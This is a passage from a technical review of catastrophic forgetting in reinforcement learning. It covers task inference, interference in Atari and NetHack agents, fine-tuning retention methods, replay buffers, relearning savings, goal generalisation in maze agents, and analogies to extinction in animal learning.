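where η sets the size of the step. Dividing by the probability makes up for the fact that some heads get fewer turns. On average, a head's score grows by η divided by its error at each step, however rarely the algorithm draws it.

Choosing the head that predicts the most reward failed in the mazes, and the jar robot shows a likely reason. Its clockwise and counter-clockwise heads each predict a reward of 1 for turning any jar in their own direction. The two predictions are therefore equal on every jar, and the robot can tell which one is wrong only by twisting the jar and observing the result.

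On the pendulum, the bandit did almost as well as a learner that knew the target. The maze results are weaker evidence that it identified the task, because drawing a head at random at every step also performed well there. Kessler and colleagues describe the bandit's advantage over random choice as statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.06 on the single-wall mazes, and there was no significant difference on the other set. A learner that keeps changing heads may still reach the goal of a maze by chance within its 100 steps, but a jar robot that did the same would twist the lid back and forth.

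The bandit has two known weaknesses. First, it can't identify a task that none of the heads has learned. In an unfamiliar maze with five walls, every head had large errors, so the probabilities stayed roughly equal and the choice was close to random. OWL nevertheless solved up to 40% of 100 unfamiliar single-wall mazes, about four times as many as shared replay. Second, errors from different tasks may not be comparable. If one task gives rewards often and another almost never does, the second task's head has small errors most of the time because it predicts values near zero, so the bandit may pick it too often. Kessler and colleagues chose tasks with similar errors, and accept that the bandit may need different feedback for more varied tasks.

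A single policy with memory can also infer the task. The limit of one half applies to the first attempt, before the robot has any evidence about the thread. Suppose jars arrive in batches of ten of the same kind, and the robot still gets one attempt at each. If it remembers whether its last twist worked, it opens the first jar half the time and the other nine every time, for an average of 95%. Memory doesn't help if the jars arrive in random order and a wrong twist jams the lid.

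Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, built a learner of this kind. A recurrent network reads the recent observations, actions and rewards and passes a summary to the policy. The learner also replays experience from earlier tasks. Trained on 20 simulated robot-arm tasks in sequence without task labels, it did as well as a version trained on all of them together and outperformed the methods that received a task label. Replay without the recurrent network did worse, and its results varied widely between runs.

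Replay is probably essential here. Within each stage of the jar robot's training, one direction always works, so the robot gains nothing by checking the result of its last twist. It needs experience with both kinds of jar to learn to check.

Other methods estimate which task the learner faces. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learners that hold a probability for each possible task, update it as evidence comes in and use it to choose actions. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) is closer to a bandit algorithm. At each step, its learner picks a vector that represents a task, acts as if it faced that task, and uses the rewards to narrow down the possibilities. All of these methods need informative feedback while the learner is acting.

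### Whether the learner has forgotten anything

One could object that the jar robot hasn't forgotten anything, because its trainers rewarded it for turning jars counter-clockwise and it now does so. On this view, turning jars clockwise is out of date, and a robot that still did it would have a problem.

No one can tell from the training data whether forgetting the clockwise turn is harmful. The trainers may have switched jars because the clockwise ones went out of production, or because they ran out of them until next week. The robot receives the same images and rewards in both cases, so it ends up with the same policy. Forgetting does no harm in the first case, but in the second the robot will fail when the clockwise jars return next week. Wang and colleagues therefore classify forgetting as harmful or beneficial according to what the application requires.

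*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the best case for the objection. It argues that a learner should be judged on the data still to come, not on all past tasks. In its experiments, networks classified images of digits with scrambled pixels and labels. One scrambling came back in every other task, and the rest appeared only once. A network that stored 1,000 old examples forgot the one-off tasks much faster than one that stored a million, but their average accuracy on incoming data was similar.

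The study also tested a network that lost everything, including its stored examples, at regular intervals. This hurt accuracy when each task lasted 2,000 steps but made little difference at 20,000 steps, because the network could quickly relearn the task that came back. With only ten units per layer, wiping the network improved its accuracy by preventing a loss of plasticity. None of these tasks conflicted, since each scrambling made the images look different. The results therefore concern the value of old knowledge in general, and support the objection only for tasks that never return or that the learner can relearn quickly.

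Old knowledge can also interfere with new learning. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) studies learners that build a model of their surroundings from stored experience. When the reward changed in one place, outdated samples in the buffer kept the model from adapting. Deleting only the old samples that resembled the new ones solved this without harming the model elsewhere. In the jar example, the robot would delete its experience of clockwise jars but keep its experience of light switches, which is the right choice if it will never encounter clockwise jars again.

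Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, propose a definition of forgetting that excludes justified changes of belief. They train copies of a learner on data generated from the learner's own predictions. These data contain nothing new to the learner, so its predictions should stay the same on average, and any drift counts as forgetting. They prove that a learner that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule never drifts. In their experiments, neural networks trained by gradient descent drifted even when the task stayed the same.

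By this definition, a Bayesian jar robot could switch entirely to counter-clockwise turns without forgetting anything. The usual measure of forgetting, the drop in success on the first task, would still be close to its maximum. But a score of zero on the new measure doesn't guarantee that the old behaviour is still available. Sanati and colleagues note that a classifier that flips all its answers at every step also counts as not forgetting, because the flips are consistent with its own predictions.

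If the old jars are not coming back and nothing in the robot's input distinguishes them from the new ones, the objection is therefore right about what the robot should do with the next jar. That doesn't mean the robot should erase what it learned in stage 1. A learner with two heads can turn every jar counter-clockwise by default and keep the clockwise head in case the old jars return. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026) recommends something similar for AI agents in businesses, where systems and rules often change. It distinguishes between knowledge that should influence the agent now, knowledge that should lie dormant, and knowledge that should be retired.

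The objection also fails if the robot had a task signal and lost the first behaviour anyway, as McCloskey and Cohen's network did with its word lists. It doesn't apply to the red jars in the earlier example either, because nobody rewarded the robot for turning them counter-clockwise.

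## Behaviours that could coexist but are still lost

After training on green jars, the robot in the earlier example turned red jars the wrong way, although one set of weights could have worked for both. Training on green jars changed weights that the robot also used for red jars, and since it no longer handled any red jars, nothing corrected the change.

*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a small test of this situation with two separate rooms, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The learner should get from the top left to the bottom right as fast as possible in room one, and from the bottom right to the top left in room two. The observation includes the room number, so the two behaviours don't conflict. A DQN learner spent the first third of its training in room one and then moved to room two, where its performance on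 room one collapsed. A simpler learner with separate features for each room followed the same schedule and still did well in room one at the end.

So staying away from room one did no harm when the features were separate. Shared features do little lasting harm if the learner keeps practising everything, as Rolnick and colleagues found when they trained one network on three DMLab tasks at once. In games and robotics, the effects of shared features and lack of practice are harder to separate, because a learner that gets worse at something may also stop reaching situations where it could practise it.

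### Stuck in a single game

A learner can lose a behaviour even when its task never changes, if different parts of the task need different skills. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this explains why game-playing agents stop improving. Its main example was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps, room by room. An agent trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and an extra reward for exploration quickly reached 6,600 points and stayed there, even with more training or a bigger network.

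Fedus and colleagues then copied the network and started each of the copy's games from the position where the original had got stuck. The copy, which they called the Memento agent, trained only on what came next, and its learning couldn't affect how the original played the earlier rooms. It scored up to 14,500. A newly initialised network also got past the sticking point when started there, so the copied skills weren't essential. A lack of exploration doesn't explain the plateau either, because the original agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond that point.

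Across all the Atari games, the Memento version of Rainbow (without the exploration reward) improved on the original in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. For plain DQN, the median gain was 17%. Doubling Rainbow's training time gave only 3.3%. Doubling the network's size gave 7.4% according to the paper's main text, but no gain according to its appendix.

The 25% probably overstates the effect of interference, because the Memento agent spends all of its training on the late part of the game, whereas the original must play through the early part every time. Doubling the original's training time doesn't give it the same concentrated practice. The median gain also fell to 11.9% when the Memento agent had to start from many different high-scoring positions, although Fedus and colleagues point out that this is a harder problem.

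In a second, more direct experiment, they divided each game into segments by the current score, trained the network on one segment and measured how its prediction errors changed in the others. They held the Q-learning targets fixed, so neither moving targets nor a change in the agent's behaviour could explain the results. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the errors everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in the other four. In Breakout, training on late segments harmed predictions in early ones more than the reverse. The Memento agent had made significant progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout but not in Pong or Q*bert, where learning mostly carried over between segments. We would expect this pattern if interference caused the plateaus, but the comparison covers only four games.

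The agent also practised the segments of Montezuma's Revenge unevenly. Early on, nearly all the samples it drew from its replay buffer came from the first segment. Later, almost all came from the last one, and after that the balance swung between segments. Rainbow makes this worse by drawing samples with large prediction errors more often. But Fedus and colleagues note that even uniform sampling can drift, because an agent that lingers near the limit of what it has learned fills its buffer with experience from there. A replay buffer therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps practising every segment.

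These agents are old, but later work has found the same kind of interference in simpler problems. Liu and colleagues measured how much each update increased the prediction errors on stored experience. They trained 360 agents with a target network (a slowly updated copy that supplies the Q-learning targets) on two standard control problems, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-part arm. The agents with the most interference also fell furthest from their own best performance. Networks with larger hidden layers had more interference, so extra capacity didn't protect them. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how interference in the value estimates increases interference in the policy, and vice versa. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that language models also forget within a single training run, and that replay reduced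 this forgetting.

Some of this loss may be a normal part of learning. When Sanati and colleagues applied their measure of forgetting to a DQN learner on the pole-balancing task, forgetting rose while the learner was taking in new information and fell as its prediction errors declined. In their supervised experiments, the networks that forgot least were not the ones that learned fastest.

### Skills the learner has to reach first

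Suppose the trainers lock the jars in a cupboard. The robot already knows how to open jars, but it first has to learn to open the cupboard, and it may have forgotten how to open jars by the time it reaches them. The robot still needs this skill, because losing it reduces the reward it earns on its current task.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, study this problem in fine-tuning, the further training of a network that has already learned something else. They call the situations near the start of a task CLOSE, and those that the learner can reach only by passing through CLOSE they call FAR. They describe two ways to lose FAR:

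- In a *state coverage gap*, the pre-trained policy is good in FAR but has never learned CLOSE, like the robot at the cupboard.
- In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert. It is decent everywhere, but its small errors add up, so it rarely gets as far as FAR.

Either way, nearly all the early training data come from CLOSE, and the shared weights carry the changes over to FAR.

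In one of their toy examples, the policy has only two weights. The learner walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes the number −c on the way out and c on the way back. If o is the observation, its log-odds of stepping right are

$$wo + b$$

which is b − wc on the way out and b + wc on the way back. A gradient step that raises the log-odds by 1 + c² on the way out also raises them by 1 − c² on the way back, where (for c below 1) this makes the learner worse. With c = 0.5, the two changes are 1.25 and 0.75, the same ratio as for the green and red jars. At c = 1, the learner can change its behaviour on the way out without affecting the way back.

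Wołczyk and colleagues started with a learner that could already make the return trip. It forgot more when c was small and when the apple was far away. Distance matters because the learner can't practise the return trip until it reaches the apple, and reaching a distant apple takes more training.

They found the same effect in a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The network had already mastered the last two stages. It trained with SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy method with a replay buffer. Each stage had its own output head, so the stages couldn't conflict, and any damage had to come through the shared layers. With plain fine-tuning, the network forgot the last two stages before the robot reached them, and it learned the whole sequence no faster than a network trained from scratch.

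*Behavioural cloning* largely prevented this. It stores situations from the earlier training and penalises the policy for departing from its old choices in them. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With behavioural cloning, the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time.

Wołczyk and colleagues also varied the number of new stages before the familiar ones. The table shows how much the earlier training helped the network learn to push an object around a wall. A score of 0 means the network learned no faster than an untrained one, and 1 means it succeeded every time from the start. EWC, which the OWL learner also used, penalises changes to important weights.

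| New stages before the familiar ones | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The uncertainty intervals for plain fine-tuning all include zero, so its downward trend may be noise. The gap between plain fine-tuning and behavioural cloning, however, is large in every row.

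Two further tests help to identify the cause. When the familiar stages came first, the robot practised them from the start and didn't forget them, and plain fine-tuning worked about as well as the retention methods. In the other test, Wołczyk and colleagues created the new stages by adding a constant to every sensor reading in the two familiar tasks. A constant of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 or more caused total forgetting. The robot had to make the same movements in both versions, so a need for opposite movements can't explain the loss.

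In one experiment, an agent was pre-trained on Montezuma's Revenge from Room 7 onwards and then played from the beginning. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. Behavioural cloning and EWC both kept the success rate stable. Behavioural cloning also led to higher scores in the full game than plain fine-tuning did, whereas EWC sped up learning but levelled off at a lower score. When pre-training started from other rooms, behavioural cloning prevented the initial drop in all except Room 14.

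### Why NetHack is a less clear case

NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network that other researchers had trained to imitate AutoAscend, the best NetHack-playing program, on 115 billion recorded steps. The network scored about 5,200 points but, unlike AutoAscend, rarely left the first level, so later levels counted as FAR. They fine-tuned it with a version of PPO and then tested each method on 1,000 games per run:

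| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| New network | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

*Kickstarting* penalises departures from the pre-trained policy in the situations the learner is visiting now, whereas behavioural cloning uses stored situations. Kickstarting scored 10,588, twice the previous best for a neural network. Plain fine-tuning lost almost 90% of the original score and did worse than training a new network.

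Wołczyk and colleagues attribute the collapse to the imperfect cloning gap, but losing skills on unvisited levels is probably not the whole explanation. The pre-trained network already spent most of its time on the first level and still scored about 5,200. Unless a few unusually deep games supplied most of those points, fine-tuning must also have damaged the network's play on the first level, which it visited constantly. Kickstarting's success also suggests this, since it directly protects only the behaviour the learner is currently using. In Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, where the learner began in unfamiliar situations, kickstarting failed completely because it made the learner copy a policy that had not learned how to act there.

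Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in a side branch of the dungeon, gives better evidence that a skill is forgotten when it is absent from training. The agent reaches the puzzle only after getting past the early levels. Kickstarting did not preserve the skill well, while behavioural cloning rehearsed it throughout with recorded AutoAscend games. However, solving the puzzle brings no immediate reward, so a learner may also abandon it for something that is rewarded sooner.

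The comparison has another weakness. Plain fine-tuning used a bonus for random behaviour, which encourages exploration but could gradually erode a copied policy. The runs with retention methods did not use this bonus, which may explain some of the difference in results.

### Four ways to park a car

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, SAC and Drama on a simulated car. Drama learns a simulation of its surroundings (a *world model*) and trains a PPO policy inside it. Each learner trained on perpendicular parking, then diagonal parking at 25° and at 50°, then parallel parking, with 500,000 steps for each task. When Nolle and colleagues instead mixed the four tasks throughout training, each learner did about as well as it had on each task alone, so one policy could handle all four.

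When trained on the tasks in sequence, PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after switching to 25° parking. PPO's backward transfer over the whole sequence was −0.904. If this is a difference in success rates, PPO must have parked successfully at least 90% of the time, on average, just after learning each of the first three tasks, and less than 10% of the time by the end. Drama's world model didn't help it retain earlier skills. Nolle and colleagues suggest that knowledge of how the car moves may carry over between tasks, but that the policy using it is specific to one task.

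SAC kept its skill at perpendicular parking until about step 1.25 million. Its replay buffer held a million steps, so it still contained all the experience of perpendicular parking at step 1 million and none by step 1.5 million. When performance began to fall, perpendicular parking still made up about a quarter of the buffer.

The skill was eventually lost, although the timing suggests that replay delayed the loss. Nolle and colleagues conclude that off-policy learners are more robust because they can reuse old experience. But PPO and SAC differ in many other ways, and the study didn't vary the size of SAC's replay buffer.

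In the reverse order, with parallel parking first, PPO and Drama again forgot earlier tasks after the switches, while SAC retained them as long as it had enough old samples. All three did worse on the later tasks than they had in the original order. Nolle and colleagues suggest that parallel parking created a bias that made the other tasks harder to learn.

Parallel parking was an odd task to start with, though, because none of the learners had mastered it even when trained on it alone. PPO levelled off at a success rate of about 60% after a million steps. The reward favoured facing one direction, so a car that parked facing the other way would have had to turn 180° to earn the full reward. PPO learned the task after Nolle and colleagues corrected this and retuned the training settings. The reversed sequence therefore began with 500,000 steps of training on a poorly designed reward, which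 may have contributed as much as the order did to the difficulty on later tasks.

### Varying the size of the replay buffer

Denker and Gepperth (2026) varied the size of the buffer in *CRoSS*, a set of simulated robot benchmarks. A DQN learner had to move a robot hand to ten target positions in turn, with 5,000 steps for each. The observation included the target, which acted as a task signal. When trained on one target at a time, the learner always reached 100% accuracy. After the full sequence, its accuracy across all ten targets was about 11% with a buffer of 5,000 steps, 23% with 10,000 and 39% with the largest buffer.

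The paper gives the size of the largest buffer as 20,000 steps in one place and 50,000 in another. A buffer of 20,000 steps would cover only the last four targets. If the buffer held 50,000, it covered all ten, and the learner still failed most of the time with all of its experience available.

Denker and Gepperth attribute the low accuracy to catastrophic forgetting, because the learner could master each target alone. Their rewards suggest that forgetting isn't the only cause. In a faster version of the benchmark without physics, the average reward per step with the smallest buffer was 0.63 just after training on each target and 0.59 at the end of the sequence. The learner may have kept moving the hand roughly towards the targets but stopped short of them, or it may never have reached them reliably during the sequence. Training on all ten targets at once would have shown whether the network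 could learn them together.

The scores on individual targets also varied a lot during training. The average reward for the third target was 0.53 just after training on it, 0.69 after the sixth target, −1.18 after the seventh and −1.32 after the ninth. After the tenth, it rose to 0.64 without further training on the third target. A test after the ninth target would have suggested that the behaviour was gone.

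In another CRoSS benchmark, the loss was more gradual. A wheeled robot with a camera had to follow coloured lines and switch on the correct lamps. Each of the 150 tasks used four tracks, and each new task replaced only one of them, so the original tracks disappeared from training little by little. The robot's average reward on the first task fell from 1.41 to 1.31 after five tasks, 1.05 after ten and −0.54 after all 150.

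### When practice never stops

If old behaviours disappear only because the learner stops practising them, continued practice should prevent any drop. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) tested this with two pole-balancing problems in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They made three tasks from each problem by transforming the four numbers that describe the cart and pole in three different ways, none of which lost information, and adding a task label. All the learners mastered the three tasks when trained on them together, but forgot the earlier ones when trained on them in sequence.

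Pusch and colleagues then added the tasks one at a time but kept training on all the earlier ones, with equal amounts of data from each. They tested the old tasks every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each stage. With all four algorithms, performance on an old task dropped sharply after at least one new task was added, then recovered partly or completely. The drop still appeared when the learner kept its old replay buffers and optimiser settings. Testing only at the end of each stage could easily have missed the drop.

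Rewriting the shared weights can therefore damage a behaviour that the learner is still practising, but practice then repairs much of the damage. For the two versions of SAC, the drop in performance wasn't necessary for learning the new task. Pusch and colleagues tested networks along a straight line between the weights before and after each stage. On average, these did nearly as well on the first task as the networks at either end, and better than the networks that training passed through in between.

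The robot-arm test in which the familiar stages came first fits this explanation, as does the gradual loss in line following. But none of the experiments measures how much each cause contributes. Liu and colleagues' two learners had the same schedule of visits, but one was a neural network and the other a linear model, so they differed in more than whether the rooms shared features. In NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent goes depends on its policy, so an agent that plays the early levels badly also gets less practice on the later ones. Replay doesn't separate the causes either, because it uses old experience to repair shared weights.

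Over long training sequences, agents can also lose plasticity, meaning they become worse at learning. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports this in Rainbow and DQN agents that cycled repeatedly through ten Atari games. If such an agent does badly when an old game returns, it may have forgotten the game, or it may have become worse at learning any game. Comparing it with a new network trained on the same game would reveal a general decline in learning, but measuring how much of the old skill is left requires testing the agent before any retraining.

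## What remains of the first behaviour

A robot that turns nearly every jar counter-clockwise may have lost the clockwise turn altogether, or its weights may still hold most of what it learned about that turn, with no effect on its choices. Its success rate on clockwise jars is close to zero in both cases, so researchers use two other tests to look for what is left.

The first measure is how long the robot takes to relearn the behaviour. The trainers bring back the clockwise jars and compare the number of attempts it needs with the number it needed the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory this way in the 1880s, and psychologists call the time saved *savings*. The two-lever softmax policy had none. A large network may have some, but the robot might relearn quickly because it kept its skill at finding and gripping lids, which would help it learn either direction, even if it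 lost the direction of the turn. The time it needs to learn something new of similar difficulty is therefore a better comparison than the time it needed as an untrained network.

The second test is how the policy behaves in new situations, such as facing a lid unlike any in training or choosing between two objects. Two policies that act identically throughout stage 2 can behave differently in these situations because of what they learned in stage 1.

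### Relearning ones and twos

*Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks* (Ashley, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, compared several measures of forgetting. In the main experiment, a small network learned to identify handwritten digits, shown one at a time. It trained on ones and twos until its running accuracy stayed above 90% for five images, then on threes and fours, and then on each pair again. The pairs didn't conflict, because no image ever had two correct answers.

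The network named 96% of new images of ones and twos correctly after the first stage and 8% after the second. But it needed only 49 images on average to relearn them, compared with 117 the first time. General practice with digits doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the network needed 123 images to learn threes and fours in the second stage, while a network that started with them needed only 106. Ashley also cites a 1989 study by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who repeated McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment. Their network relearned the sums involving one faster than it learned a third set of sums.

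The network probably forgot less than its 8% score suggests. A network that had forgotten everything and guessed among the four digits would score 25%. This one had just been trained on a stage where the answer was always "three" or "four", so it had probably learned to give one of those answers to any image. It could do that and still keep much of what it had learned about telling a one from a two. Comparing only its outputs for "one" and "two" would test this.

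Ashley then repeated the experiment with four common optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. The relearning score is the length of the first stage divided by the length of the third, averaged over 500 runs. A score of 1 means relearning was no faster than the original learning, and a higher score means it was faster.

| Optimiser | Accuracy on ones and twos after stage 2 | Images in stage 1 | Images in stage 3 | Relearning score |
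|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 26% | 60 | 49 | 1.80 |
| Plain gradient descent | 8% | 106 | 52 | 3.43 |
| Adam | 2% | 83 | 136 | 0.67 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 2% | 136 | 155 | 1.18 |

RMSProp kept the most accuracy, but plain gradient descent had the best relearning score, partly because it learned slowly the first time and so had more room to improve. In absolute terms, RMSProp relearned the digits slightly faster.

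With Adam, the network relearned the ones and twos somewhat faster than it learned the threes and fours, which took 162 images. This suggests that it retained something from the first stage. Relearning the ones and twos took longer than learning them originally, but that comparison is less fair because the network learned everything slowly after the first stage.

The thesis also covers two reinforcement learning problems, Mountain Car and Acrobot, but neither experiment tested for savings. A fixed rule chose the actions, and the network only learned to predict the return. The task never changed, so there was no earlier behaviour to relearn. Ashley instead measured how much the network's internal activity overlapped between situations, and how much an update in one situation changed the error in another.

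The ranking of the methods changed with the problem and the measure. Plain gradient descent had the least interference between examples on the digits, the most in Mountain Car and the second least in Acrobot. On the digits, RMSProp retained the most accuracy even though its internal activity overlapped more than that of two other methods. Ashley concludes that no single measure captures forgetting. The overlap and interference measures describe how easily a network might forget, so they can't show how much of an old behaviour is left.

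### Preferences that outlast their training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested behaviour in new situations. They used PPO to train agents to find an object in a small maze, with a new maze in every episode. The agent received an image of the whole maze, a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The object, such as a red cross, stayed the same throughout a stage. All agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second object for another 3 million. With 12 possible first objects and eight possible second ones, this gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents.

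Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. Each agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs in 100 mazes. Training had never required a choice between two objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically.

To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose A over B with probability

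$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, not counting near-ties. One number per object therefore summarises an agent's choices fairly well, which would be impossible if the agent often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

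Averaging the scores of all objects that share a colour or shape shows what each agent had learned to look for. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, though one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black mattered least, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Training on the first object still affected the agents' choices after they trained on the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent that trained only on the red cross. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first object scored much higher than they did in matched agents that had trained on something else first.

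When the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the new feature became less attractive. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong order effects when the objects had nothing in common.

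They explain these results with a model that replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers. In a simplified version, each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a target v*, and divides the increase equally between its two features. If w is the list of feature values and φ is a list with a 1 for each feature of the goal and 0 for the rest, a full stage of training changes w to

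$$w + \frac{v^* - \phi\cdot w}{\phi\cdot\phi}\,\phi$$

With a target of 1 and all features starting at 0, the final values are:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

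In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 when stage 2 begins, because it is red. Only 0.5 is left to add, and half of that goes to the cross shape. In the full model, some features are also learned faster than others, with crosses learned more than five times as fast as black, and training on one feature can affect another.

When Brown and Young fitted the model to all 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, it correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 88% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage was right in 77%, so the earlier training mattered. A version that left out the order of the stages was right in 87%, which suggests that order effects are real but explain little of the variation. The model also made useful predictions for two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents.

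These results don't show that a behaviour survives training on its opposite. When Brown and Young trained agents to study persistence, stage 2 didn't include the first object, and nothing rewarded the agents for avoiding it. The values for blue and diamond stay at 0.5 in the second row of the table because no update applies to them. If the stage 2 mazes had also contained a blue diamond, going to it would have wasted time, and the full model's equations would have lowered its value.

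Still, the preferences lasted through 3 million steps in a network with shared weights, which is notable because the robots and game agents in earlier experiments lost skills they had stopped practising. The preferences may have lasted because the maze agents kept practising how to move through a maze, and only their preference for the first object went unused. Brown and Young trained one agent per sequence, always with PPO, so other algorithms may behave differently.

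### Extinguished fears

The question of whether an old behaviour is gone or only suppressed is much older in animal research. A rat that repeatedly gets a shock after a tone soon freezes when it hears the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call *extinction*. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 explains both stages with an update much like the one for the table of lever values, in which the rat's expectation of a shock moves a fraction of the way towards what happens. According to this model, enough tones without shocks should return the expectation to zero and leave nothing of the original learning.

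*The computational nature of memory modification* notes that researchers widely reject this prediction, because the old response can return without any new pairing of tone and shock. It may return after time has passed (*spontaneous recovery*), after a shock without the tone (*reinstatement*), or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response (*renewal*). *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* cites reports of renewal in people, rodents and pigeons. Renewal also affects behaviour learned for a reward. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* describes the usual experiment, in which animals learn to give themselves a drug in one place, stop doing so in a second place where the drug is unavailable, and then return to the first.

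The psychologist Mark Bouton concluded that extinction creates a second memory, "tone, no shock", which competes with the first. The animal's location helps determine which memory it retrieves. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* describes this as the accepted view.

This is good evidence that animals keep more than their current behaviour shows, but the comparison with the jar robot is imperfect. Animals can observe where they are being trained, so the place can serve as a task signal. The robot's camera images could have given it a similar signal if it had learned each direction in a different workshop. Extinction is also gentler than a reversal, because the animal stops getting the old outcome but isn't rewarded for doing the opposite.

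In 2010 Gershman, Blei and Niv proposed an explanation of why the first memory survives. On their account, an animal assumes that hidden situations, or *latent causes*, produce what it observes, and it learns separately about each one. When its observations change abruptly, it infers a new cause. It then learns about that cause and leaves the old association unchanged.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 95% of tones bring a shock under the old cause and 50% do under a possible new one, and the animal starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the new cause. A tone without a shock has a probability of 5% under the old cause and 50% under the new one, so each such tone multiplies the odds in favour of the new cause by ten. After two the odds are even, and after three they are 10 to 1 in favour of the new cause. Three tones without a shock are far too few to weaken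 the old association much.

If that is right, removing the shocks gradually should work better. Four tones with a shock and one without multiply the odds of a new cause by

$$10 \times \left(\frac{0.50}{0.95}\right)^4 \approx 0.77$$

so the old cause remains the better explanation. The animal then treats the missing shock as a fact about the old cause and revises the old association. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports an experiment in which this happened. Fear did not return after the shocks became gradually rarer, either with time or after a new shock. It did return after ordinary extinction, and also after a schedule on which the shocks became more frequent.

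So the same theory predicts that some kinds of training suppress an old association and others weaken it. However, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports that a procedure called retrospective extinction erased a memory, and finds that latent-cause models can't explain the result.

An ordinary policy network does not infer a new cause when the rewards reverse. Gradient descent changes the same weights whether the reversal is sudden or gradual. OWL's separate heads come closest to this kind of inference, but OWL was given each maze's identity during training, whereas an animal has to work out when a new situation has begun.

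### Rats and salt

In the experiments described so far, an old response returned or a new one took over after some relevant experience. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) reversed a behaviour without retraining. Their rats had always had enough salt. A lever sometimes came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to avoid the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

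Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that produce a strong craving for salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and gnawed at it, although no salt water came. They had never tasted strong salt while craving it, and every previous appearance of the lever had been followed by salt water they disliked.

A learner that stored only a value for the lever couldn't behave as the rats did. The stored value would be strongly negative, and only new rewards could raise it. The rats seem to have learned that the lever means salt, and whether that was good or bad depended on the state of their bodies. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* had already described a cue's attraction as depending on both past learning and the body's current state.

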